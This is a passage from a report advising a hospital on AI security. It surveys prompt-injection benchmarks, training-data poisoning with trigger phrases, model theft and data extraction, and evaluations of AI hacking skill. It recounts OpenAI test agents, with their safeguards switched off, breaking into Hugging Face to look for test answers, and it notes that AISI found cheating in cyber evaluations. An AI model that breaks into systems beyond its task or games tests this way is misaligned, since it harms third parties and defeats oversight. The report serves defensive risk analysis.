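*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, reports a higher average attack success rate than the competition. The average was 19.6% when a language model judged the attacks and 15.4% under a simpler automated check. The benchmark includes several older models and these runs used no added defences, so the average is a poor guide to a well-protected new system. *INFUSE* also measures how attacks affect an agent's assigned tasks, which the competition did not. By the judge's count, GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its tasks without an attack and 62.6% when the material contained an injection, so an attacker can disrupt an agent's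 work as well as steal from it.

These tests quickly become outdated. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated its competition several times up to August 2026 and has since opened a larger contest against agents in the software that customers use. Prompt injection remains practical against any assistant that reads text from strangers, and an attacker needs little more than the ability to write.

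### Data poisoning

Prompt injection affects a model while it is running, whereas data poisoning happens beforehand. If someone poisons a hospital's reference documents, the hospital can undo the damage by restoring an earlier copy. Poisoned training data is harder to fix because its effects are spread through the model's weights, so the developer may have to retrain the model.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests the earlier assumption that larger models are harder to poison because they learn from more text and an attacker must corrupt a fixed share of it. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained a trigger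 phrase followed by gibberish, so a successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever it met the phrase.

A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data. When the team poisoned the fine-tuning of finished models, success again depended more on the number of bad examples than on their share. This matters for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters, because its training set may come from many departments and a few hundred documents are easy to slip in.

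Souly and colleagues chose gibberish output because it is harmless and easy to detect. Their experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a model something subtler, such as writing insecure code for one customer. The models they tested had at most 13 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters, and the planted behaviour would have to survive later training.

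Getting material into a training set can be cheap, however. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied image collections made up of lists of web addresses, some of them on lapsed domains that anyone could buy. They calculated that $60 would have given an attacker control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections. The remedy is to publish a fingerprint of every file, so that developers can reject any file that has changed.

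Ordinary testing may miss data poisoning. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. The poisoned model made more harmful medical statements but scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests.

Poisoning a large commercial model is feasible in principle, but there is little public evidence that criminals do it. They would have to wait months for a new model and could not be sure of the outcome, whereas a planted email can produce a result the same day. The risk is more immediate for organisations that train on material from the public or from many contributors.

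### Altered inputs

Many AI systems sort inputs into categories, such as scans with and without a tumour. An attacker can calculate a small change that makes the system put an input in the wrong category, even though a person would notice little or no difference. This works because the model has learned statistical patterns that differ from the features people look for.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The model they targeted classified it as a speed-limit sign in 84.8% of the frames they filmed from a moving car. The team knew the model's internals. An attacker without that knowledge can develop the attack on a similar model, because inputs altered to fool one model often fool another, although less reliably.

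In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) point out that insurers may use models to check claims, which gives some providers a financial reason to adjust an image or a billing code until the model approves it. The attacker in this case is an insider who already controls the input and can resubmit it.

The main defence is to train the model on altered examples. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported about 74% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images, the best result at the time. The model still misclassified roughly one altered image in four, after more than a decade of research on a simple task.

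Attackers routinely alter inputs when they can try repeatedly and see the outcome, as with spam filters and malware detectors. Altering inputs is less practical against a road camera or a hospital scanner, where vandalism or a stolen password is usually easier. Owners can limit the harm by having a person check decisions that involve large payments or affect treatment, and by watching for many near-identical submissions.

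### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by sending it a large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Developers do this with their own models to make smaller versions, a process called distillation. The same method works on a competitor's model through an ordinary customer account, usually in breach of the terms of service.

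A copy trained on a model's answers is never exact. It learns to behave like the original on the kinds of questions the thief asked, and the thief still needs a base model and computing power. Recovering actual weights through a public interface has worked only in part. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). That layer is a small fraction of a model and cannot answer questions by itself. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make the method harder.

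In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the accusation, and outsiders cannot easily check how much the exchanges improved the rivals' models. A provider can limit the number of requests, look for groups of accounts that behave alike and give less detailed output, but someone copying a model slowly looks much like a busy customer. Most hospitals can rank this risk low because they own no model that a competitor would want. Their exposure is that someone could steal their API keys and send the requests from the hospital's account.

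### Recovering training data

Language models memorise some of their training text, especially passages that appear in it many times. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got ChatGPT to abandon its usual conversational style and reproduce memorised passages. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct examples, some of which contained people's contact details. OpenAI blocked the method after the team reported it, but the memorised text was still in the weights.

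The attacker in that experiment accepted whatever text the model produced. Recovering one chosen person's record is much harder, unless the attacker already knows the words that precede it. A related attack, membership inference, tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set, which can be sensitive by itself if the set consists of patients with one disease. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2017) showed that the attack could work on models trained with hospital discharge records. But *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods did barely better than guessing on large language models in most settings, partly because such models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times.

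A hospital that trains a model further on its own letters loses much of that protection, because the set is small and training repeats the letters many times. The simplest remedy is to leave the letters out of training and let the assistant look them up, since the hospital can check permissions on a lookup but not on something the model has memorised. Developers can also train with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the result, but this reduces quality. When Google released VaultGemma, a small model trained this way, in September 2025, it said the model was about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

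### How permissions turn an error into a breach

Under least privilege, a hospital booking assistant has only the access it needs to manage appointments, so if it follows a planted instruction, it can do little worse than mishandle a booking. If it can also search all patient records and email anyone, the same mistake can send those records to a stranger, causing a reportable breach.

The programmer Simon Willison has warned about combining access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders and a way to send information out. EchoLeak depended on all three. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of data theft, but an agent that can delete things or make payments can still do harm without sending information out. David C suggests judging the possible damage by imagining that the attacker directly controls every tool the model can use.

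An agent can cause the same damage without an attacker if it misunderstands its task. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises the British agency's warning that a single failure in an agent with too many privileges could quickly become a serious incident, partly because agents act faster than people can review their actions. Limiting an agent's permissions therefore protects against both mistakes and attacks, even when nobody understands why the model went wrong.

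Staff may also fail to notice the breach. The winning attacks in Gray Swan's competition generally left no trace in the agent's reply. A log of the agent's actions usually exists, but few employees will read a long one after a routine request. An agent's failed attempts to use its tools are a more useful warning, because attackers usually need several tries.

### The internal AI tool in the Binance theft

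On 29 October 2026 thieves took more than $6.3 billion in digital assets from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers, and North Korea rejected the claim. In an initial report on 3 November, Binance said that an internal AI tool played a role in only one step of the months-long campaign behind the theft.

The campaign began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team tried to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common software installer. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). By then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and who their colleagues were. In September they approached a second employee with a fake job offer, and a "coding assignment" infected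 that employee's work computer.

On 20 October the attackers used this computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices. On one of them they found a permission to deploy containers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to deploy a container and ran the script that started the theft.

Binance's statement, quoted in The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. News coverage of the report does not explain what the tool did or how the attackers misused it. They may have manipulated a model with planted text, or used the first employee's login to a tool that could already run commands on colleagues' machines. The case is good evidence that intruders can use an internal AI tool to move from one computer to others, but it isn't evidence of prompt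 injection.

The theft also depended on a fake recruiter, stolen credentials and a deployment permission on an engineer's computer, and a company could have stopped it at any of these points. Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, which suggests that it considered the tool more than incidental to the theft. Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) reports that Binance is repaying customers who lost funds. By 3 November, Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the stolen funds.

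### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face without a human attacker directing them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit vulnerabilities, and had switched off their safety restrictions for the test. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and broke in to look for them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

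The agents got in through the software that processes datasets uploaded by users. Two flaws let a dataset expose secrets on the machine processing it and run code there, the same kind of weakness as a model file that carries instructions. From that machine they collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of servers) over a weekend. They also reached the systems that hold Hugging Face's source code, according to the company's later technical report, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days.

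The agents took little compared with the access they had. Hugging Face says they opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test or a similar one, and read some technical records of search queries. It found no tampering with the public models, and its published software was clean. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), which draws on a review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports instead that the agents copied three partial datasets of solutions to the other test. Both counts could be right if the agents opened five datasets and copied parts of three, but neither source confirms this. The Indian Express' *After Hugging Face was attacked by AI agents* reports that the agents did not find the solution they wanted.

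Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, including the preparations outside its network. Most of them failed, but the number of attempts let the agents replace each failed route with another. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that the agents ran every potentially destructive cloud command as a simulation. Hugging Face could not have relied on that restraint, because an intruder with the same credentials who wanted a ransom would have had reason to run the commands for real.

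Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack by linking signals that might each have looked like noise. Its engineers then tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It advises other organisations to vet such a model before they need one. A hospital without suitable hardware could ask whether its incident-response contractor has one ready.

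The repair work was extensive compared with the amount of data lost. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It hired outside forensic specialists, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised its users to change their access tokens. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

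Hugging Face gives no total for the cost of the attack. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to build cyber defences, but that request was for a new project and does not measure the damage. Users do not seem to have left. The Indian Express reports that uploads rose 58% in the two weeks after the attack, when the company was also campaigning for open models. California has sued OpenAI over the breach (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI says every major AI developer faces the same problem.

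## Measuring the threat from criminals who use AI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no safety restrictions, and no criminal was behind them. Their attack is evidence of what capable models can do, but it does not measure how criminals use the models they have. Tests measure capability, the most a model achieves under conditions the tester chooses. Incident reports measure incidence, the number of real attacks and the harm they do. A hospital that planned from capability alone could spend money on defences against attacks nobody carries out, and one that planned from incidence alone would have defences that lag behind the models, which improve while agencies are still collecting reports.

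### What the cyber ranges measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking skill partly on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Testers give a model a goal and a starting computer, then record how far it gets without help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that represents a small, weakly defended company. It could not complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, but AISI noted that it got stuck on the ordinary IT parts, so the failure is only weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. A newer version of the model completed both ranges.

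AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a firm doing sensitive commercial research, with separate zones for office, management and research systems, and software that watches individual machines for signs of attack. To succeed, a model had to obtain the scrambled password of the research zone's chief administrator. AISI planted no route for an attacker, and Britain's NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete path to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

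AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the cyber range in every completed run. The times and costs below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
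| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Several news reports gave the time as about five hours. That was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median is a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

A model with a true success rate of about 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time, so twelve successes in twelve attempts do not rule out a rate that low. More importantly, every run took place on the same network, Zero Energy. The runs show that the models can reliably break into that network, but not what share of other networks they could break into.

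Some of the conditions helped the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards against cyberattacks, and the range had no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms. Its systems lacked the latest patches, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no passwords, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after getting in. AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network separately, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

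Other test conditions put the models at a disadvantage. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve them (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Real networks also contain forgotten machines and careless users, which Zero Energy lacked. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the range may be more secure than many organisations' live networks.

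The models' methods matter at least as much as their scores. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges.

### Hiding from defenders

Zero Energy offers no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as Haigh also pointed out. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills, tested evasion separately in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 100% of the tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models scored about the same on evasion tasks (52% and 51%).

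Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This may not contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and AISI's network had a password protection switched off. A policy that cites either result should list which defences were running in the test.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professional testers with several AI agents on a working university network of about 8,000 machines, which is closer to practice than a simulation. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, finished second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, but reported more false findings than the professionals did. The university had authorised the test, so the study does not show how an agent would fare against defenders trying to remove it.

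The growth in models' cyber capability is clearer than its current level. AISI estimates the longest task that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it put the doubling time for this length at eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI cautions that the time a person needs for a task does not always match how hard it is for a model. In July 2026 it also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to read the records of a run before concluding that a model has the skill being tested.

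A criminal who wanted to reproduce Zero Energy would need a model with weak or missing safeguards, a way into a network, and enough time before anyone reacted. Haigh still thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organisations unaided. The NCSC advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

### What agencies report from real attacks

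Official warnings in autumn 2026 focused on agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that direct AI agents through an intrusion. Developers often write them for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own network and report the weaknesses. An operator types a goal in ordinary language, and the framework divides it into tasks. Agents run the commands, and the results determine what they try next. The best known framework is ARTEX, which its developer released in the summer of 2026. It has no model of its own but can connect to models from many companies.

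The NCSC said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors had told the agency about incidents involving frameworks. The attackers worked faster, more cheaply and more thoroughly than people without such tools. But the NCSC found that they exploited no new weaknesses, and that a typical attacker could already obtain everything the frameworks' tools offered.

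The NCSC's phrase indicates the direction of the change but not its size. Reports to an agency can rise because attacks increase, because victims learn to recognise a framework, or because a public warning prompts them to report. ARTEX's release shortly before September makes a real increase plausible. The reports are also likely to miss less visible uses of AI. Frameworks generate conspicuous network activity, but a victim sees little sign that a criminal used a chatbot to improve a fraudulent email.

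The US agency CISA also said in November that it had observed and responded to "numerous incidents" involving frameworks in federal agencies, in state, local and tribal governments, and in organisations that run critical infrastructure. The statement, quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, gives no count. In October, India's cyber-security agency concluded, much like the NCSC, that AI had found and exploited conventional weaknesses faster than human attackers.

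Agreement between agencies that deal with different victims is better evidence about the attackers' methods than any single figure. It is weaker evidence about numbers, partly because agencies and journalists reuse one another's material. The FBI's alert on ARTEX, for example, includes a count of control panels that Censys made by scanning the internet, so articles that repeat the count add no new measurement.

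Individual breaches show that the threat is real, but not how common such attacks are. The European Commission suffered an intrusion in October, reportedly through ARTEX. The Jakarta Post lists the Canadian government and a British government department as targets of separate AI-assisted attacks. Engadget identifies one British victim as the Department for Work and Pensions, some of whose online services were down for days. Large public bodies attract investigators and reporters, but a small clinic might never learn how an intruder got in.

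Reuters also surveyed 16 firms, most of which reported more breaches in November. That could be as few as nine firms, and a count of firms does not show how many breaches each one saw. A single campaign can also change a month's figures. On 16 November attackers used a flaw in Optimizely, a service that many companies use to improve their websites, to put malicious code on the sites of at least 178 organisations. Monthly surveys are useful as an early warning, but the rise would have to appear in several later months to count as a trend.

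The best-documented attacks are often ones where the attacker made a mistake. Google found an AI attack system on a server that someone had left open to the internet. In July the security company Palo Alto Networks was able to watch another campaign because the attacker's agent had accidentally published its files, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*. Such records are excellent evidence of how an attack worked, but they are a poor sample of attackers because careful ones don't leave their files exposed.

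### How the ARTEX figures changed in retelling

The FBI published its alert on 13 November. According to the text in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a variety of attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. These cases may not be typical, because the FBI gave neither an average time nor the number of intrusions that took longer or failed.

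In one campaign, attackers used a compromised backup service, ConnectWise Cloud Backup, to attempt sign-ins to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* wrongly reports these attempts as successful. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* correctly explains that the figure does not mean 2,250 confirmed breaches. A reader who saw only the first article could greatly overestimate the damage.

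Censys's count of more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet needs similar care. Some may belong to researchers or legitimate testers, and a scan cannot find panels on private networks, so the number of criminals using ARTEX could be higher or lower than the count. The firmest figure in the alert is the roughly 67,000 people whose personal information was stolen from South Korean financial institutions, because it describes a completed harm.

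Attackers' own records can also mislead. Amazon's decoy systems captured the activity of ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November, but Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. Google reports that attackers have had to deal with invented details and even nonexistent targets. An analyst who finds a list of victims in an agent's files therefore has to check it against the victims' systems.

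Not all ARTEX incidents count as ordinary crime. Greig (2026) notes in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that both criminals and states use the tool. The security company CrowdStrike attributed breaches of about 140 targets in 11 days to a Chinese group it calls Vapor Panda. Spies and extortionists might enter through the same flaw, but they would cause a hospital different losses, and different police or intelligence agencies would respond.

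Coincidence is another source of error. The FBI issued its alert during a run of disruptions in the US, including a Microsoft 365 outage and a nationwide halt to flights. Four days later, *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reported that officials had not linked any of the outages to ARTEX or to AI. Investigators had already traced several to technical faults.

### What a percentage leaves out

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* presents 84% as a share of attacks in its headline, but in the article it is the share of surveyed victims who experienced a ransomware attack in which criminals used AI. The two shares can differ widely. If 100 victims each suffered five attacks, and 84 of them saw AI in only one, AI would have played a part in 84 of 500 attacks, or about 17%.

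An intrusion "linked" to AI could be one that an AI agent ran, or one that started with an email the victim thought a chatbot had written. Victims often cannot tell whether or how AI was used, so a survey of them collects beliefs as well as evidence. It also leaves out organisations that blocked every attack, so it cannot measure the risk to an average organisation. Nor does it show whether a successful attack would have failed without AI.

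A percentage increase is hard to interpret without the starting number. A 119% rise in attacks could mean that 16 cases became 35, or that 16,000 became 35,000. It could also mean that the company counting them had gained customers or had started to classify more attacks as AI-related. A useful figure comes with the number of organisations observed in each period and uses the same definition of an AI-related attack throughout.

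A source's business can also bias its figures. Security companies see attacks that no public agency sees, so policy authors should not dismiss their data. But a company that sells protection against ransomware gains when readers believe that ransomware is getting worse, and its customers may not resemble other organisations. Policy authors can guard against this by checking the method and the raw count, and by preferring sources that also publish findings against their own commercial interest. Mandiant, for instance, wrote in March 2026 that it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

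According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google recorded 141 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited between January and August 2026, against 127 in the whole of 2025. Over the same eight months, the number of new flaws published each month rose from 5,045 to 10,740. Attackers had exploited about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, though they have had less time to exploit the recent ones.

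Google warns in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* that a single campaign, or a software maker's timetable for announcing flaws, can change the monthly total because the counts are so small. Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, but August alone had 22, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. Annual totals rose and fell before frameworks became common, with 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025*. Google thinks most of the recent growth in exploitation comes from flaws that were already public, and suggests AI as a possible reason.

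### Time to exploit

Figures attributed to Google put the average time to exploit at 1.3 years in 2020 and 1.6 days in 2026. The 2020 figure is more than ten times Google's own earlier average for that year. OpenNET's *Google проанализировал уязвимости, в 2023 году задействованные для совершения атак* lists Google's averages as 63 days for 2018–19, 44 days for 2020, 32 days for 2021–22 and five days for 2023.

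The 1.3-year figure more closely resembles data from the Zero Day Clock, a public website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* reports that the site's average exploit time falls from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026. The figure may come from this dataset or a similar one, but the link is unconfirmed, and a policy should not cite it as Google's own measurement.

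The Clock includes only vulnerabilities that attackers are publicly known to have exploited, which makes its results look more alarming than they are. Tom's Hardware reports that no 2026 vulnerability in the data remains unexploited after six weeks, as expected when the dataset excludes unexploited flaws. By Google's count, more than 99% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 had no known exploitation by the end of August.

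Recent years also look faster because some of the slower attacks have not happened yet. A flaw disclosed in 2020 and first attacked in 2024 adds a four-year delay to the 2020 average. By December 2026, a flaw disclosed that June can have a delay of at most about six months, and any that attackers first use in 2028 are missing altogether. The 2026 average will therefore probably rise as slower cases are added. A fairer comparison would count, for each year, only the attacks that came within the same period after disclosure, such as 90 days.

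The choice of average also matters, because a few old flaws with delays of several years can raise the mean while hardly moving the median. Google's five-day figure for 2023 must also involve some selection or weighting. Among flaws that attackers first used after the patch, attackers used only 56% of them within a month. If the other 44% each took more than 30 days, a plain mean for the group would exceed 13 days.

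Datasets also differ on the share of zero-days. Counting zero-days as a delay of zero lowers the average delay as their share grows. The Clock shows that share rising from 31% to 73% in five years, while in Google's data it was 61% in 2020, 70% in 2023 and about 61% in the first eight months of 2026. Part of the steep fall in the Clock's average delay may therefore come from changes in which cases it records.

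Time to exploit has still become shorter, though much of the fall in Google's averages came before AI models could develop exploits. After an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more followed within a week. In late August, researchers used AI to build working attacks on newly disclosed flaws in a print-management system within a day, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. Four days after the disclosure, an attacker was attacking hundreds of organisations. A hospital should base its patching deadline for internet-facing systems on cases like these, because an average across all software is a poor guide to the risk to a particular system.

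### Old crimes and new ones

Most of the harm that agencies describe comes from familiar crimes carried out faster or more cheaply. Attackers steal passwords, use known flaws, copy data and demand money. India's agency found that frameworks cut the time from break-in to damage from days to a few hours, so victims must respond sooner, but what they lose is the same. The NCSC's account of real attacks, in which old weaknesses were enough, includes nothing like the unusual research that AISI saw in Zero Energy.

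The degree of autonomy is newer, although claims to a "first" depend on the definition. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, describes a campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025 as the first confirmed case in which AI agents carried out most of an attack, though a person chose the targets. In the July 2026 case, the agent picked its own targets after the operator sent one instruction. Google claimed in November that attackers had, for the first time in its experience, used AI to find and exploit flaws without a person involved. The attackers' system worked from newly published patches and attacked websites that had not installed them.

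Stealing computing power is an old crime, but criminals can now use stolen access to AI models (LLMjacking) to steal more access. Amazon described a campaign in which agents searched for new keys using computing obtained with stolen ones. Another campaign used live deepfakes, which are computer-generated faces or voices, to pass identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Impersonation is also an old crime, but live video checks were meant to be difficult to fake.

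The largest change may be in who gets attacked. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced crude automated scans. AI agents make it practical to examine an ordinary organisation's old web addresses, custom programs and forgotten accounts one by one. The FBI reports that ARTEX is good at exploiting neglected systems such as supplier portals and staff applications. A hospital's old booking portal may have escaped attention for years because attackers did not think it was worth an afternoon's work, but that is no longer a good reason to leave it online.

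## Setting design requirements for AI systems

The AI agents that make an old booking portal worth attacking will also examine any new system the hospital installs. The case for setting security requirements at the design stage is that other safeguards fail once an attacker controls the system, late fixes cost more than early ones, and some weaknesses in models have no patch. All three claims need qualifying, and the qualifications affect which requirements are worth their cost.

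### The case for security at the design stage

Tallam proposes that an organisation should first protect its data, models and pipelines, then add safety measures such as transparency and accountability, and keep testing both. The safety measures depend on security because an intruder who can edit the logs can falsify the record that accountability relies on, and an attacker who controls the input to a well-behaved model can still make it cause harm. Tallam supports this order with examples but does not compare organisations that followed it with others that did not.

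The argument is sound for safeguards inside the compromised system but weaker for safeguards outside it. If a hospital's bank refuses payments above a set limit, it will still refuse them after an attacker hijacks the hospital's payment agent. A designer should therefore put the most important safeguards where the agent cannot reach them. It also doesn't follow from the argument that every security measure should be funded before every safety measure. A hospital that has already restricted its assistant's access may gain more from checking how often the assistant misreads urgent referrals.

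In the Center for AI Safety's essay *Cybersecurity and AI* (about 2024), the software entrepreneur Steve Newman explains that late fixes are expensive because even a small correction requires the maker to build and test a whole new version, and every user to install it. Regulation can slow this further, as with medical devices.

Late security fixes do not reach every device. In November 2026 Google fixed a critical Android flaw that could let an attacker take over a phone without the owner touching it. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that the faulty file carries a 2017 copyright notice and that 43.6% of active devices run versions that no longer receive fixes. Google has not said whether those versions contain the flaw, and has not confirmed any attacks.

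Flaws are much easier to fix when one company runs the software for all its customers. Microsoft repaired the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. The cost argument for early security work is therefore strongest for software on equipment that other people own, such as a hospital's scanners. Policy should not assume a ratio of late to early costs, since neither Newman nor Cybernews gives one.

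The claim that some weaknesses have no patch rests mainly on prompt injection, which exploits the way a model reads instructions and data as one text. Owners often add a filter that looks for hostile text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks in which a second language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, with only the success rates of earlier versions as feedback. One filter, PIGuard, had stopped every standard attack on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded after the rewriting.

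Newer models resist prompt injection better, even without added defences. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports 949 injection tests on each of five undefended models. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. According to the paper, the zero may only mean that the test's attacks were too weak, since people who adapted their attacks have hijacked every leading model they tried. Designers can expect fewer hijackings with newer models but still have to plan for them.

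### Three objections

Some security requirements slow useful work, as critics of security-first design say, and the agencies' advice can be very restrictive. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA and four other agencies, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this rules out the hospital's assistant, because referral letters are among the most sensitive documents a hospital holds.

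Britain's NCSC sets a more workable test. It considers an agent "not ready for deployment" if its owner cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does (Greenberg, *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*). Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agency also advises organisations to start small. The hospital could let the assistant propose bookings for one clinic while staff confirm them, then widen its access once the staff know its error rate. This would delay only the assistant's powerful functions.

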